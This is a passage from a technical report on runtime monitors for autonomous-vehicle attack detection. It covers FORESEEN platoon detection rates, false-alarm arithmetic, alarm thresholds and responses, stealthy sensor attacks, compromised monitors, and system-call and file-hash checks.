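| Car 1's acceleration, constant added | 100% | 98.96% | 100% | 98.96% | 96.88% |
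| Leader's sensors, slow wave | 56.25% | 4.69% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leader's sensors, fast wave | 76.56% | 34.38% | 64.06% | 26.56% | 22.40% |
| Leader's sensors, both waves | 73.96% | 30.73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

FORESEEN's attack tables label the rows for both distance properties with the strict property's name. The totals in its statistical summary show which rows belong to each property. For car 1's radar, the loose rows add up to 781 detections and the strict rows to 536.

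On car 1's GPS distance, the strict property raised false alarms in one simulation, compared with 38 for the loose property. It still detected the slow wave on car 1's sensors in 91.67% of cases, but it never detected the fast wave. The loose property raised an alarm in 42.71% of the fast-wave simulations. That is only three more simulations out of 96 than without any attack, so most of these alarms would probably have happened anyway.

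The missed fast-wave attacks may have done little harm. According to the radar, neither follower stayed critically close to the car ahead in any of those simulations. The slow wave was more dangerous. Each time, the radar on car 2, the second follower, measured a lasting critical gap behind car 1. Car 2's GPS distance never showed this gap because it depended on the false position from car 1.

The table also shows that comparing sensors can implicate the wrong one. D5.1 suggests that a radar violation without a GPS violation may mean that someone is attacking the radar. Under the slow wave on the leader's sensors, the radar data violated the strict property in every simulation, and the GPS data did so in under 5%. Anyone applying that rule would usually have concluded that the radar was under attack, although it was the only source of correct data.

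FORESEEN also tried properties that combine distance with the difference in speed between two cars, but none raised an alarm in any of the 1,152 simulations. The two reports explain these properties differently. In D5.1, a widening gap is a reason to tolerate a short distance, whereas in D5.2 the alarm requires both a short distance and a widening gap, so a car that keeps closing in would not trigger it.

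These results concern behaviour between vehicles driving in a straight line, in simulations without perception or planning software, so they don't show how well the same thresholds would work on a full driving stack. FORESEEN derived the properties by comparing simulations with and without attacks, which may make the detection rates optimistic. The summary table for a second design, in which the cars communicate directly, has all the same figures as the table for the first. It may be a copy, so it adds little evidence.

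The thresholds also depend on road conditions. All the simulations in the table assume dry tarmac. On simulated snow the cars collided even without an attack, and FORESEEN restricted the method to dry and wet roads. Even wet roads would require new simulations and new thresholds.

### From test results to alarms per hour

D5.2 ranks the properties by how well they combine a high detection rate with few false alarms. The loose radar property comes first because it detected 73.96% of the attacks, more than any other, and only 4.64% of its alarms were false. But that share depends on the proportion of attacks in the test, which had 11 attacks for every simulation without one. If one drive in 1,000 were under attack, the loose property would raise about 395 false alarms per 1,000 drives and have a 74% chance of detecting the one attack. The strict property would raise about 10 false alarms and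 have a 51% chance of detecting the attack. In either case, more than 95% of the alarms would be false.

The 1.04% rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 96 simulations. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.7% at 95% confidence. The acceleration property caused no false alarms, but its true rate could still be about 3%.

A rate per simulation says little about life in the car, where the monitor runs all the time. Suppose it checks a contract ten times a second and each check has a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so the expected number of false alarms is

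36,000 × 0.0001 = 3.6 an hour.

Twenty such contracts would produce 72 false alarms an hour. For a single contract to raise only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the probability of a false alarm on each check must fall to about 1 in 36 million. Engineers would need about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours.

### Several violations in a row

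The usual remedy is to wait for several violations in a row before raising an alarm. If the checks were independent, two in a row would have a probability of 1 in 100 million, and the monitor would give a false alarm about once every 2,800 hours. Requiring three in a row would practically eliminate false alarms.

Successive checks are not independent, because most causes of harmless violations last longer than a tenth of a second. If low sun blinds the camera at one check, it will probably still do so at the next. The same is true of a wet road, a long bend or a slow computer.

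Suppose the overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but each violation has a 90% chance of being followed by another at the next check. The violations then come in bursts that last ten checks on average, so the 3.6 violations an hour form only 0.36 bursts. The monitor raises one alarm for each burst that is long enough.

| Violations needed in a row | Added delay | Distance at 20 m/s | False alarms an hour, independent checks | False alarms an hour, bursts |
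|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 0 m | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 2 m | 0.00036 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 8 m | practically none | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 18 m | practically none | 0.14 |
| 20 | 1.9 s | 38 m | practically none | 0.05 |

When violations come in bursts, requiring 20 in a row before raising an alarm still leaves about one false alarm every 20 hours. The real figures depend on how long harmless disturbances last, which engineers have to measure in recorded drives.

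FORESEEN's results may be an example of this. The loose property already requires 20 steps in a row, yet it fired in almost 40% of the simulations without an attack, because the gap sometimes stays low for a while in ordinary driving.

Combining monitors has the same weakness. In the simulations without an attack, the loose property fired in 39.58% of cases for each of four measurements, GPS and radar for car 1 and car 2. If the four were independent, they would all fire together in only 2.5% of cases. FORESEEN does not report how often they fired together, but the identical counts suggest that they mostly fired in the same simulations, as would be expected when GPS and radar measure the same gap and neither is falsified. If so, requiring both to fire would remove hardly any false alarms. A second monitor is more useful if its harmless errors have different causes from those of the first.

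An attacker can also evade a rule that requires consecutive violations, because one normal value resets the count. If an alarm needs 20 violations in a row, an attacker who repeatedly causes 19 and then allows one normal value never triggers it. The monitor can catch this pattern by requiring, for example, 16 violations among the last 20 checks, or by using the cumulative-sum test described earlier.

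### How much delay the car can afford

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car that brakes at 4.6 m/s² needs 20²/(2·4.6) = 43.5 metres to stop. Half a second of delay adds 10 metres. If a stationary van is 43.5 metres away when the attack begins and the car starts to brake half a second late, it hits the van at 9.6 m/s, or about 35 km/h. With a delay of 2 seconds, it hits the van at 19.2 m/s, almost its original speed.

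An engineer can work backwards from the distance at which the car has to react. Suppose the van is 60 metres away:

1. Braking takes 43.5 of the 60 metres, which leaves 16.5 metres.
2. The car covers these 16.5 metres in about 0.83 seconds.
3. If perception takes 0.2 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 to build up pressure, the monitor has about 0.43 seconds.
4. At ten checks a second, that is enough for five violations in a row, which take 0.4 seconds, but not for six.

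Braking harder, at 8 m/s², stops the car in 25 metres and gives the monitor almost another second for its check. But hard braking is dangerous for traffic behind and impossible on a slippery road, so the engineer should not rely on it.

In a platoon, the relative speed of the cars matters more than their speed over the ground. *Statistical Model Checking for the Analysis of Attacks in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernadeschi, Pagani and colleagues, 2025) describes a related FORESEEN model in which four cars normally keep 11 metres apart. If one car closes in at 2 m/s, waiting two seconds reduces the gap to 7 metres. In the paper's simulations, false position, speed and acceleration reports from car 1 could make car 1 drive into the leader and cause a pile-up.

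FORESEEN proposes two of its properties as tests to run while the platoon is driving. The first raises an alarm if the gap has been low for 2 seconds. The second checks whether the gap is low for 1.5 seconds and then stays low for another 1.5 seconds while the car accelerates hard. According to FORESEEN, the first test would ideally raise an alarm 2 seconds after an attack begins.

The delay was much longer in the worked example in D5.2, where the attack began after about 60 seconds and the strict radar property fired about 78 seconds later, at 138.3 seconds. In the meantime, the gap became critically low several times but recovered before the limit. The radar measures the real gap, so a rule on radar distance cannot fire until the attack has changed that gap. If the attack falsified the reported positions, comparing the radar distance with the GPS distance might have detected it earlier.

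The length of the 2-second period is also uncertain. FORESEEN's published script keeps only every tenth sample, so if the simulator recorded ten samples a second, which D5.1 describes as typical, 20 steps would last 20 seconds. The detection rates would then come from a much slower test than the one proposed for the road.

### Logging and reporting

The simplest response is to record the alarm and send it to people who can investigate. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes software standards, has a common format for this. Its *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Protocol* (2025) describes programs called security sensors, which report events to a manager. Each of the car's electronic control units usually has its own manager, which filters the events and sends the remaining ones to a reporter. The reporter may pass them on to the manufacturer's security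 operation centre.

The basic message is only 8 bytes long, so it fits into a single message on an ordinary CAN bus:

| Field | Size | Possible use for a contract monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol version and options | 8 bits | – |
| Manager | 10 bits | the control unit that reported the event |
| Sensor | 6 bits | which copy of a monitor reported it |
| Event type | 16 bits | the contract that failed |
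| Count | 16 bits | number of violations combined in this message |
| Reserved | 8 bits | – |

Manufacturers can define 32,767 event types, nearly half of those possible, so each contract could have its own. The message can also carry a time stamp and other data, such as the robustness value or the identity of the object concerned. An optional authenticator lets the recipient check that nobody has forged the message or changed it on the way, but it does not help if an attacker controls the monitor that reported the event.

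The filters affect thresholds because they change how violations are reported. An aggregation filter can combine 600 violations from one minute into a single message with a count of 600. Another filter in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager* (2024) forwards only every nth event. That suits frequent, harmless events, but it could drop the only violation from a short attack.

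AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Intrusion Detection System* mentions that the reporter may add the car's position before forwarding an event, but AUTOSAR leaves the reporter's design to manufacturers. The protocol has no commands, so its messages cannot make the car brake. Reporting can help protect other cars of the same model, but it will not prevent a collision that is two seconds away.

Somebody also has to read the false reports. At 3.6 false alarms an hour, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive five hours a day would produce 18,000 a day. At one per 1,000 hours, it would produce five a day.

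### Correcting the command

A faster response is to change the dangerous command and let the car continue. REDriver does this for planned trajectories. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* does it for individual commands from adaptive cruise control by placing a program called an enforcer between the controller and the car. The enforcer can suppress a command, delay it or insert one of its own.

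The enforcer uses a hybrid automaton, a model that combines driving modes, such as "cruise" and "decelerate", with equations for how speed and distance change in each mode. The controller issues one command a second. The enforcer uses the equations to predict what will happen before the next command, so it can act between commands.

In the paper's example, the car must stay more than 10 metres behind another car, which drives at a constant 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The car starts 95 metres behind it at 10 m/s, and a faulty controller accelerates too much. Without the enforcer, the gap falls below 10 metres. With it, the drive runs as follows:

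| Time | Gap | Controller's command | Enforcer's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 98.9 m | accelerate | delays the command until 1.29 s |
| 2.0 and 3.0 s | over 100 m | accelerate | passes it on |
| 5.22 s | 100.0 m | none | inserts "cruise" |
| 9.0 s | 79.2 m | accelerate | suppresses it |
| 10.67 s | 70.0 m | none | inserts "decelerate" |

After 15 seconds the gap was still 55.6 metres. The car was driving only about 1 m/s faster than the car ahead and was slowing down. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average, a small fraction of the one second between commands.

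The enforcer acts very early in this example. It suppressed the acceleration at a distance of 79.2 metres and a speed of 19.4 m/s, although the safe speed at that distance is about 32 m/s on the paper's curve, which assumes braking at 6 m/s². Its first correction was unnecessary for safety, because the car was slower than the one ahead and the gap was growing. A passenger would hardly notice the 0.29-second delay that correction caused, and an early threshold is acceptable when the response is this mild.

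An enforcer works only if a safe command is always available. The paper calls a property enforceable if every permitted state has at least one action that leads to another permitted state. If a van appears 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, no command can prevent the collision. The method also applies only to certain classes of hybrid automata, for which a program can always compute what happens next.

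The evidence comes from one simulated drive with a faulty controller and a car ahead that never brakes. The paper leaves noisy sensors and attackers to future work. If an attacker falsified the distance, the enforcer would have the same weakness as REDriver.

### Switching to a simpler controller

If a controller is hijacked, correcting its commands one at a time may not be enough. The Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto and colleagues described in 1998, adds a simple, verified controller as a backup to the main one, which performs better but is too complex to verify. A monitor checks the main controller and switches control to the backup when safety is at risk.

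The threshold depends on what the simple controller can do, since it must take over while it can still prevent a collision. If the simple controller brakes at 4.6 m/s² and the handover takes half a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s has to switch to it at least 53.5 metres before a stationary obstacle. The simple controller should already be running by then, because starting a backup can take several seconds, as it did in Guardauto.

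Simplex protects only against the dangers its monitor checks for. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, injected faults into the high-level commands of a simulated car on a motorway. Each command was safe at the time but could make the car miss a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or use up its fuel budget. Their monitor predicts where a command will lead over the next few steps. If it predicts a collision risk or a failed mission, it rejects the command, and the car keeps to its lane and slows down.

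They ran each method 108 times:

| Method | Successful missions | Faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, checks driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Checks the present state of the mission | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Predicts driving safety and the mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The monitor in the third row detected 41% of the faults, but the mission completion rate was not even one percentage point higher than with no monitor. It usually reacted after the mission had become hard to save, and it used the fallback about 30 times per run.

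The car completed 52 to 54% of its missions with a prediction of one or two steps, and 72 or 73% with four to eight steps. When there was no fault, the rate at which the monitor rejected good commands was 1% for one step, 8% for four, 11% for six and 2% for eight. Tsai and Hariri recommend four steps as the best compromise, but eight steps gave fewer false rejections and the same success rate. The success rates in this test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six runs per setting, too few to choose between the settings.

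A better fallback might have prevented many of the 30 failures, but a better threshold would have prevented few. The fallback had activated in all 30 runs but was not enough, and the monitor had detected the fault late or not at all in only nine. Twenty-four of the runs failed on basic driving safety, and 21 happened in dense traffic.

Tsai and Hariri studied faults and did not simulate attackers. But a hijacked planner could send the same kinds of commands as a faulty one. A smaller test also suggests that the monitor does not depend on one type of planner. When a learned controller replaced the rule-based one, the monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%, with 36 runs per method.

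### Stopping in the lane

A car can also stop where it is, as LD3 does after a localization attack. This requires neither a route nor a complete second driving system. Tsai and Hariri use a similar fallback that keeps to the lane and slows down, but it has failed in dense traffic, so slowing down is not always safe.

The danger of a needless stop depends on the traffic behind. Suppose another car follows at 20 m/s, and its driver reacts after one second and brakes at 4.6 m/s². If the self-driving car also brakes at 4.6 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of 20 metres. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver needs 38.5 metres, which is more than many people leave. At 2 m/s², the stop takes ten seconds and 100 metres, which gives the driver behind time to adapt. Gentle braking is the better response unless the alarm concerns a nearby obstacle.

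Even a gentle stop can leave the car in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. The car also needs at least one reliable source of its position to stay in its lane.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of a mistake

An engineer can put these considerations into one inequality. Let P be the probability that an alarm is caused by an attack. C is the cost of responding when there is no attack, and B is the harm that the response prevents when there is one. Responding is worthwhile if P·B is greater than (1 − P)·C, which is the same as

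P/(1 − P) > C/B.

The left side is the odds that the alarm is genuine, which equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. For FORESEEN's loose radar property, that ratio is 73.96/39.58, or about 1.9. For the strict one, it is 50.76/1.04, or about 49. If one drive in 1,000 is under attack, the odds after an alarm are about 0.0019 for the loose property and 0.049 for the strict one.

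The cost ratios in the next table are invented and serve only to show the method.

| Response | C/B | Justified by a loose alarm? | Justified by a strict alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and report | 0.0001 | yes | yes |
| Correct the command | 0.01 | no | yes |
| Switch to a simpler controller | 0.03 | no | yes |
| Stop in the lane | 0.1 | no | no |

One monitor can therefore have several thresholds, with a mild response at the lowest and a stop at the highest. The same alarm may justify a stop in an empty car park but not on a busy motorway, because C is much larger on the motorway.

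The result depends heavily on how common attacks are, which nobody knows. If the rate were one drive in a million, the odds of an attack after a strict alarm would be about 1 in 20,000, and the alarm would not justify even the first response in the table. A monitor for such rare attacks needs a far lower false-alarm rate than 96 simulations could confirm.

Raising the threshold also reduces B, because a later response prevents less harm. In the earlier example, a car that braked half a second late hit the van at half its original speed, and one that braked two seconds late hardly slowed down. A mild early response can make up for part of the delay. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² while the monitor waits half a second for more evidence, it stops after 49.0 metres instead of 53.5. If the violations end, it releases the brake and has lost only 1 m/s.

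The cost C should include false alarms that someone causes on purpose. An attacker who knows which violation makes the car stop can try to trigger it on a motorway. This attacker does not need to avoid detection, because the harm comes from the car stopping in response to the alarm.

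## Attacks and designs that component checks do not cover

Threshold checks do not flag deviations below the threshold, so an attacker who knows the contracts can try to do harm stealthily by keeping every monitored quantity within its limits. Other attackers may target the monitor itself. Some driving systems also have too few internal messages for component contracts to cover.

### Attacks that look like normal driving

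An attack that escapes one detector may still trigger another. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, therefore asked when an attack can escape every detector that reads the same data. Let p_FA be the probability that a detector raises an alarm without an attack, and p_TD the probability that it raises one during an attack. They call an attack ε-stealthy if every possible detector satisfies, at all times,

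p_TD ≤ p_FA + ε.

With ε = 0.01, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the attack at most 6% of the time. If engineers lower its threshold until the false-alarm rate reaches 20%, it detects the attack at most 21% of the time.

A detector can only exploit the difference between the probability distributions of sensor data from normal and attacked drives. Khazraei and colleagues measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. An attack is ε-stealthy if the divergence over the whole recording is at most log(1/(1 − ε²)), or about 0.01 for ε = 0.1. Because this limit covers the whole recording, adding up small differences over time, as the cumulative-sum test does, gains a detector little.

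In such an attack, the controller receives a consistent but false account of where the car is. It corrects the false position just as it would in a normal drive, and its corrections move the real car out of place. Two properties of the system make this easier:

- **The vehicle drifts if nothing corrects it.** At 25 m/s, a heading error of 0.01 radians moves a car sideways by 0.25 metres every second. The faster a system drifts, the sooner the attack does harm.
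- **The controller normally corrects errors quickly.** The false position then soon resembles one from a normal drive. For vehicles with nonlinear motion, a better controller can therefore make an attack harder to detect.

The attacker must know how the vehicle responds to commands and be able to replace the camera images, and often other sensor readings. The attacker does not need to know the sensor noise or the perception network. If linear equations describe the vehicle's motion well, knowing those equations is enough. Otherwise, the attacker also needs a good running estimate of the vehicle's real state, or must accept that a more harmful attack is easier to detect. Khazraei and colleagues expect the attacker to change the camera's firmware or driver, or to intercept its connection to the controller. They doubt that someone could produce the images by shining lasers at a sensor from outside.

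The theory was tested on a simulated car that kept to its lane at 25 m/s. One neural network turned camera images and the measured heading into steering commands. A second network estimated the car's distance from the lane centre for two detectors, a cumulative-sum test and a chi-squared test, which compares the squared residual with the expected noise. In 1,000 simulated attacks, the car drifted to one side of the road while the detectors' average alarm rate stayed at its normal 5%.

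The simulation is better evidence than the accompanying calculation. One condition of the theory limits how abruptly the controller may react, and the paper reports a value of 0.0106 against a limit of 0.032. But the numbers it lists multiply to about 0.032, which puts the car right at the limit. A car that fails the theory's conditions may still be vulnerable, because they are sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The theory also shows only that suitable false images exist. Producing them on a road with other vehicles in view could be much harder than in a simulation where only the lane lines matter.

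### Tighter limits, other sensors and a cap on the harm

Tighter limits help against an attacker who stays just below a threshold. For example, AVMON's more accurate predictions reduced how far such attacks could push a vehicle off course. But tighter limits barely help against an ε-stealthy attack, because detections and false alarms rise together.

A sensor that the attacker can't reach is a better defense. The theory covers every detector that reads the falsified data, and both detectors in the lane-keeping test used only the camera-based position and the heading. A genuine position from another source would have diverged from the false one as the car drifted. But the extra sensor has to measure the quantity that the attack changes, and genuine wheel speeds, for example, would reveal little about a slow sideways drift.

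Engineers can also accept that some attacks will go undetected and calculate how much harm they could do. Take the earlier yaw-rate check, which never raises an alarm if the residual stays at or below b. A constant residual of b moves a car at speed v sideways from its predicted path by about

½·v·b·t²

after t seconds. At 15 m/s with b = 0.05 rad/s, this is 1.5 metres after two seconds and 3.4 metres after three, enough to reach the next lane. With b = 0.02, it is 0.6 and 1.4 metres. A second contract that keeps the car within half a metre of its trajectory would stop the drift in the first case after about 1.2 seconds, provided the reported position is genuine.

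Based on the same formula, the car could slow down when it loses an independent source of position, for example in a tunnel. Halving the speed halves the sideways error an attacker can cause in a given time and shortens the braking distance by more than half. A mechanical or electronic limit on how fast the steering can move would cap the harm further, if the hijacked software cannot change it.

### When the attacker controls the monitor

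This report has so far assumed that the monitor itself is trustworthy. An attacker who controls it can suppress alarms or raise false ones. What else the attacker can do depends on the monitor's permissions. If the monitor only reads messages and writes to a log, the attacker can use it to hide an attack but not to steer the car. An attacker who controls a program like REDriver, which rewrites trajectories, could steer the car into another vehicle.

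A separate program can at least check that the monitor is still running, by raising an alarm if the monitor stops sending it regular messages. This detects a monitor that has crashed or been shut down, but not a hijacked one that keeps sending the messages.

The attacker may also leave the monitor alone and change what it reads. Suppose the planner sends the monitor a safe trajectory but sends control a different one that passes through the van. The monitor correctly reports that its copy satisfies the contract. Control could prevent this by accepting a trajectory only with the monitor's signed approval of that exact message. But if the monitor failed, control would have no trajectory it could accept, so the car would need a safe fallback.

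Three defences reduce these risks, but each shifts trust to something else.

**Isolation** separates the monitor from the components it checks. *Multi-IF* (Cheng, Bai and colleagues, 2020) ran Autoware's localization and mapping components in virtual machines and observed them from outside, and Guardauto uses the same arrangement. An attacker inside localization would have to break out of its virtual machine to reach the monitor. This defence relies on the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, and on the hardware they share. Isolation does not ensure that localization's messages are true.

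Authenticating messages prevents outsiders from forging or changing what the monitor reads, and adding a counter or a trustworthy time stamp also prevents them from replaying old messages. But the receiver still has to trust the sender and how the sender stores its secret key.

**An independent sensor path** gives the monitor its own data, for example from a radar wired directly to the monitor's computer. An attacker who has hijacked the main sensor drivers cannot alter these readings. The monitor still depends on the radar's firmware and calibration, and spoofed radio signals could cause false readings. If the same server delivers updates to the monitor and the driving stack, an attacker who breaks into that server could compromise both.

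### Patterns of system calls

A hijacked program can do harm without publishing a single wrong message, for instance by copying location data to an outside server. No input/output contract covers this. Multi-IF instead analyses a program's system calls, which Guardauto's guards also check. It learns from normal operation only, in three steps:

1. It records the calls of one component in windows of one second and collects all short sequences that occur, grouped by length.
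2. For each new window, it counts how often the known sequences of each chosen length appear and divides by the total number of calls. Unfamiliar behaviour changes these frequencies.
3. A one-class support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary around normal examples, classifies anything outside the boundary as abnormal.

Combining sequence lengths greatly reduced false alarms for Autoware's localization. Checking single calls alone gave a false alarm rate of 5.8%, and checking sequences of eight calls alone gave 75%. Checking both together gave 0.417% and detected all the abnormal windows.

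| Recordings | Abnormal recordings detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware localization | 100% | 0.417% |
| Autoware mapping | 100% | 0.667% |
| ADFA-LD, a public set of Linux attacks | 83.6% | 18.9% |

Each Autoware rate corresponds to a single false alarm, in about 240 normal windows for localization and 150 for mapping. If these rates held on the road, they would still mean 15 false alarms an hour for localization and 24 for mapping. The 100% result is also limited, because all the abnormal windows came from one test program, which gathered data on resource use, sent it to a remote server and tried to disrupt other services. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that driving programs repeat the same work, which may have made the test program easy to recognize, so they also used ADFA-LD, whose attacks resemble normal activity much more closely. They chose the sequence lengths by comparing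 results on the test recordings, so all three rates may be optimistic.

Every software update can change the normal pattern. Retraining is practical, since extracting the features for localization took about seven minutes and training took seconds. But someone has to make sure the new training data contains no attack.

Multi-IF would probably miss an attack that changes only a calculation. In one collision that Hong and colleagues simulated, the hijacked GPS driver added an offset to a coordinate. Adding the offset requires no system call, but a contract on position could detect the changed coordinate.

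### File hashes and learned detectors

Many components depend on files that should not change during a drive, such as neural network weights. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, protect such files on a small model car. The car's main computer periodically calculates a hash of the object detector's weights and configuration. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. If the hash differs from a stored reference, the computer restores the original files and switches to a backup perception module.

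The detector's files were changed five times in each test condition, with the car moving at 0.5 to 1.75 m/s and checks running every one, three or five seconds. The check detected every change. In one run, it took 0.030 seconds to detect the change and 0.002 seconds to restore the files. In another, the car still stopped at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack.

The short detection delay probably depended on when the change happened. If someone changes a file at a random moment, a check that runs every five seconds detects the change after 2.5 seconds on average and five at most. A car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in five seconds. Checking more often takes more computing time, and Tsai and colleagues suggest that a full-size car check only its safety-critical files, perhaps at updates and restarts.

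A hash check raises almost no false alarms, except when someone installs a legitimate update without updating the reference hash. But it works only if both the stored reference and the program that calculates the hash are protected from tampering. If the developers' build contains malicious code, its hash will still match the reference. The check also misses code that an attacker changes only in memory, and it cannot detect false sensor signals.

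To detect sensor attacks, Tsai and colleagues trained seven classifiers on the laser-attack recordings of Abrar and Hariri described earlier. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It detected 89.4% of the attack samples, and 80.1% of its alarms were correct. Since about half the samples were normal, it must have raised false alarms on about 22% of the normal ones.

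In a second test, the same classifier did much better, raising false alarms on 3.98% of normal samples and missing no attacks. The two results are inconsistent. The first test used equal shares of normal and attack data, while the second used 3,893 normal and 13,902 attack samples, and the chapter does not explain this difference. Although the chapter calls the method anomaly detection, the classifiers were trained on examples of the attack, so neither test measures how well they would detect a new one.

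The next table compares the methods on five attacks. The entries follow from the data each method reads and are not test results.

| Attack | Contract monitor | System calls | File hashes | Learned detector on motion data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hijacked program leaks data but publishes correct messages | no | likely | only if a file changed | no |
| Someone swaps class labels in the detector's configuration | if class and movement disagree | unlikely | yes | only if the car moves unusually |
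| A planner changed only in memory plans a path through a listed van | yes | only if its calls change | no | perhaps, once the car moves |
| A laser blinds the depth camera | if another sensor detects the obstacle | unlikely | no | yes, if similar to the training attack |
| Changed camera firmware sends false but normal-looking data | no | perhaps, during the break-in | if the check covers the firmware | no |

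The theory of stealthy attacks sets a statistical limit on detectors that read sensor data. The last row is a useful addition to this theory because getting false data into the car usually requires changing a file, running new code or intercepting a connection, and each of these can leave traces that other checks look for.

### Driving systems trained end to end

In a system trained end to end, one neural network turns sensor data into a trajectory or directly into steering and speed commands. In its early 2024 release notes for version 12 of its supervised driving software, Tesla described a single network that had replaced its hand-written code for city streets. Autoware 2.0's optional neural planner is a milder version of this design.

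Such a network may compute something like an object list internally, but as thousands of numbers without agreed meanings or units. Engineers cannot easily write a contract that requires every vehicle within 80 metres to appear in them. Several checks at either end remain possible:

| Check | Network outputs a trajectory | Network outputs commands |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor messages are recent and agree with one another | yes | yes |
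| Trajectory is feasible and within the speed limit | yes | no, but speed and steering limits still apply |
| Car keeps a safe distance | with a separate object list | with a separate object list, at the present moment |
| Command fits the trajectory | if a separate controller follows it | no |
| Car moves as commanded | yes | yes |

A trajectory is therefore worth keeping as an output even if the network could steer directly, because a monitor can use it to reject the next few seconds of driving before they happen. If the network outputs only commands, the monitor has to predict the car's path from the current steering and speed, which gives little warning of a turn the network is about to make.

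The separate object list has to come from a second perception program. The lane-keeping simulation similarly used one network to steer and another to estimate the position for the detectors. Both networks read the same camera images, so the false images misled both. A second program that uses LiDAR or radar would be harder to mislead in the same way.

Finding the source of a problem is harder in a single undivided network, because an engineer can trace it only to the inputs or to the network as a whole. File hashes work as well as they do in a modular system, since the network's weights are still files. Dividing the network into components would not remove the danger of stealthy attacks, because the results of Khazraei and colleagues apply to both designs.

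### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Every guarantee about a driving system depends on a step from a model to a real car. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) explains that a guarantee that holds in the model also holds for the real system if the assumptions connecting the model to the world are true. If an assumption is false, the proof may still be correct, but it no longer applies to the car.

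A review of 104 papers on control, verification and run-time checking of systems that combine software and physical machinery collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Each assumption could have several labels. Of the 637 labels assigned, 53.8% concerned the model and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Papers that guarantee safety often didn't state what they assumed about the quality of perception, although a missed obstacle can make any such guarantee useless. Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, and most papers treated a network as just another mathematical function.

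These percentages describe a hand-picked collection, which excluded papers on security, so they show little about how security researchers state their assumptions. But the gaps that Li and colleagues found also occur in the contracts for a driving stack:

- **Missing data.** One paper in the survey guarantees safety only if at most k of any m successive measurements are missing. The braking rule used earlier has no such limit, so it does not define how many lost object lists the car can tolerate.
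- **The starting state.** Many safety guarantees hold only if the system starts in a certain range of states. Someone could switch on the self-driving software when the car is already too close to a lorry, and no planner could then meet the RSS distance at once.
- **Outside tools.** A guarantee may depend on a simulator, a risk map or a network trained by someone else. Both the speed-limit rule and LD3 trust the road map. An attacker who changes the map changes what these checks accept.

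Separate teams can also make assumptions that contradict each other. *Eliminating Inter-Domain Vulnerabilities in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ruchkin, Rao and colleagues, 2015) describes a self-driving car that follows another and must decide when to brake. The car measures distance with LiDAR and position messages from the other car, and speed with a speedometer and GPS. A common reliability analysis determines which sensors may fail and assumes that the rest give genuine data. The control analysis assumes that the set of sensors never changes and that at least half of them are trustworthy.

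Suppose an attacker can falsify the radio messages and the GPS but cannot reach the other two sensors. In clear weather, two of the four sensors are trustworthy, which is just enough. In fog, the LiDAR stops working, and only one of the remaining three is trustworthy. The car's only distance reading then comes from the attacker. The reliability analysis treated the radio link as a backup for the LiDAR, and the control analysis did not cover fog.

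Ruchkin and colleagues argue that component contracts alone cannot solve such problems, because most security concerns affect many components at once. They propose contracts for the engineering analyses, so that a program can check during design whether one analysis breaks an assumption of another. The same assumption could also be checked at run time. After each sensor failure, a monitor would count the working sensors that an outsider cannot easily reach, and the car would slow down if they made up less than half of all working sensors.
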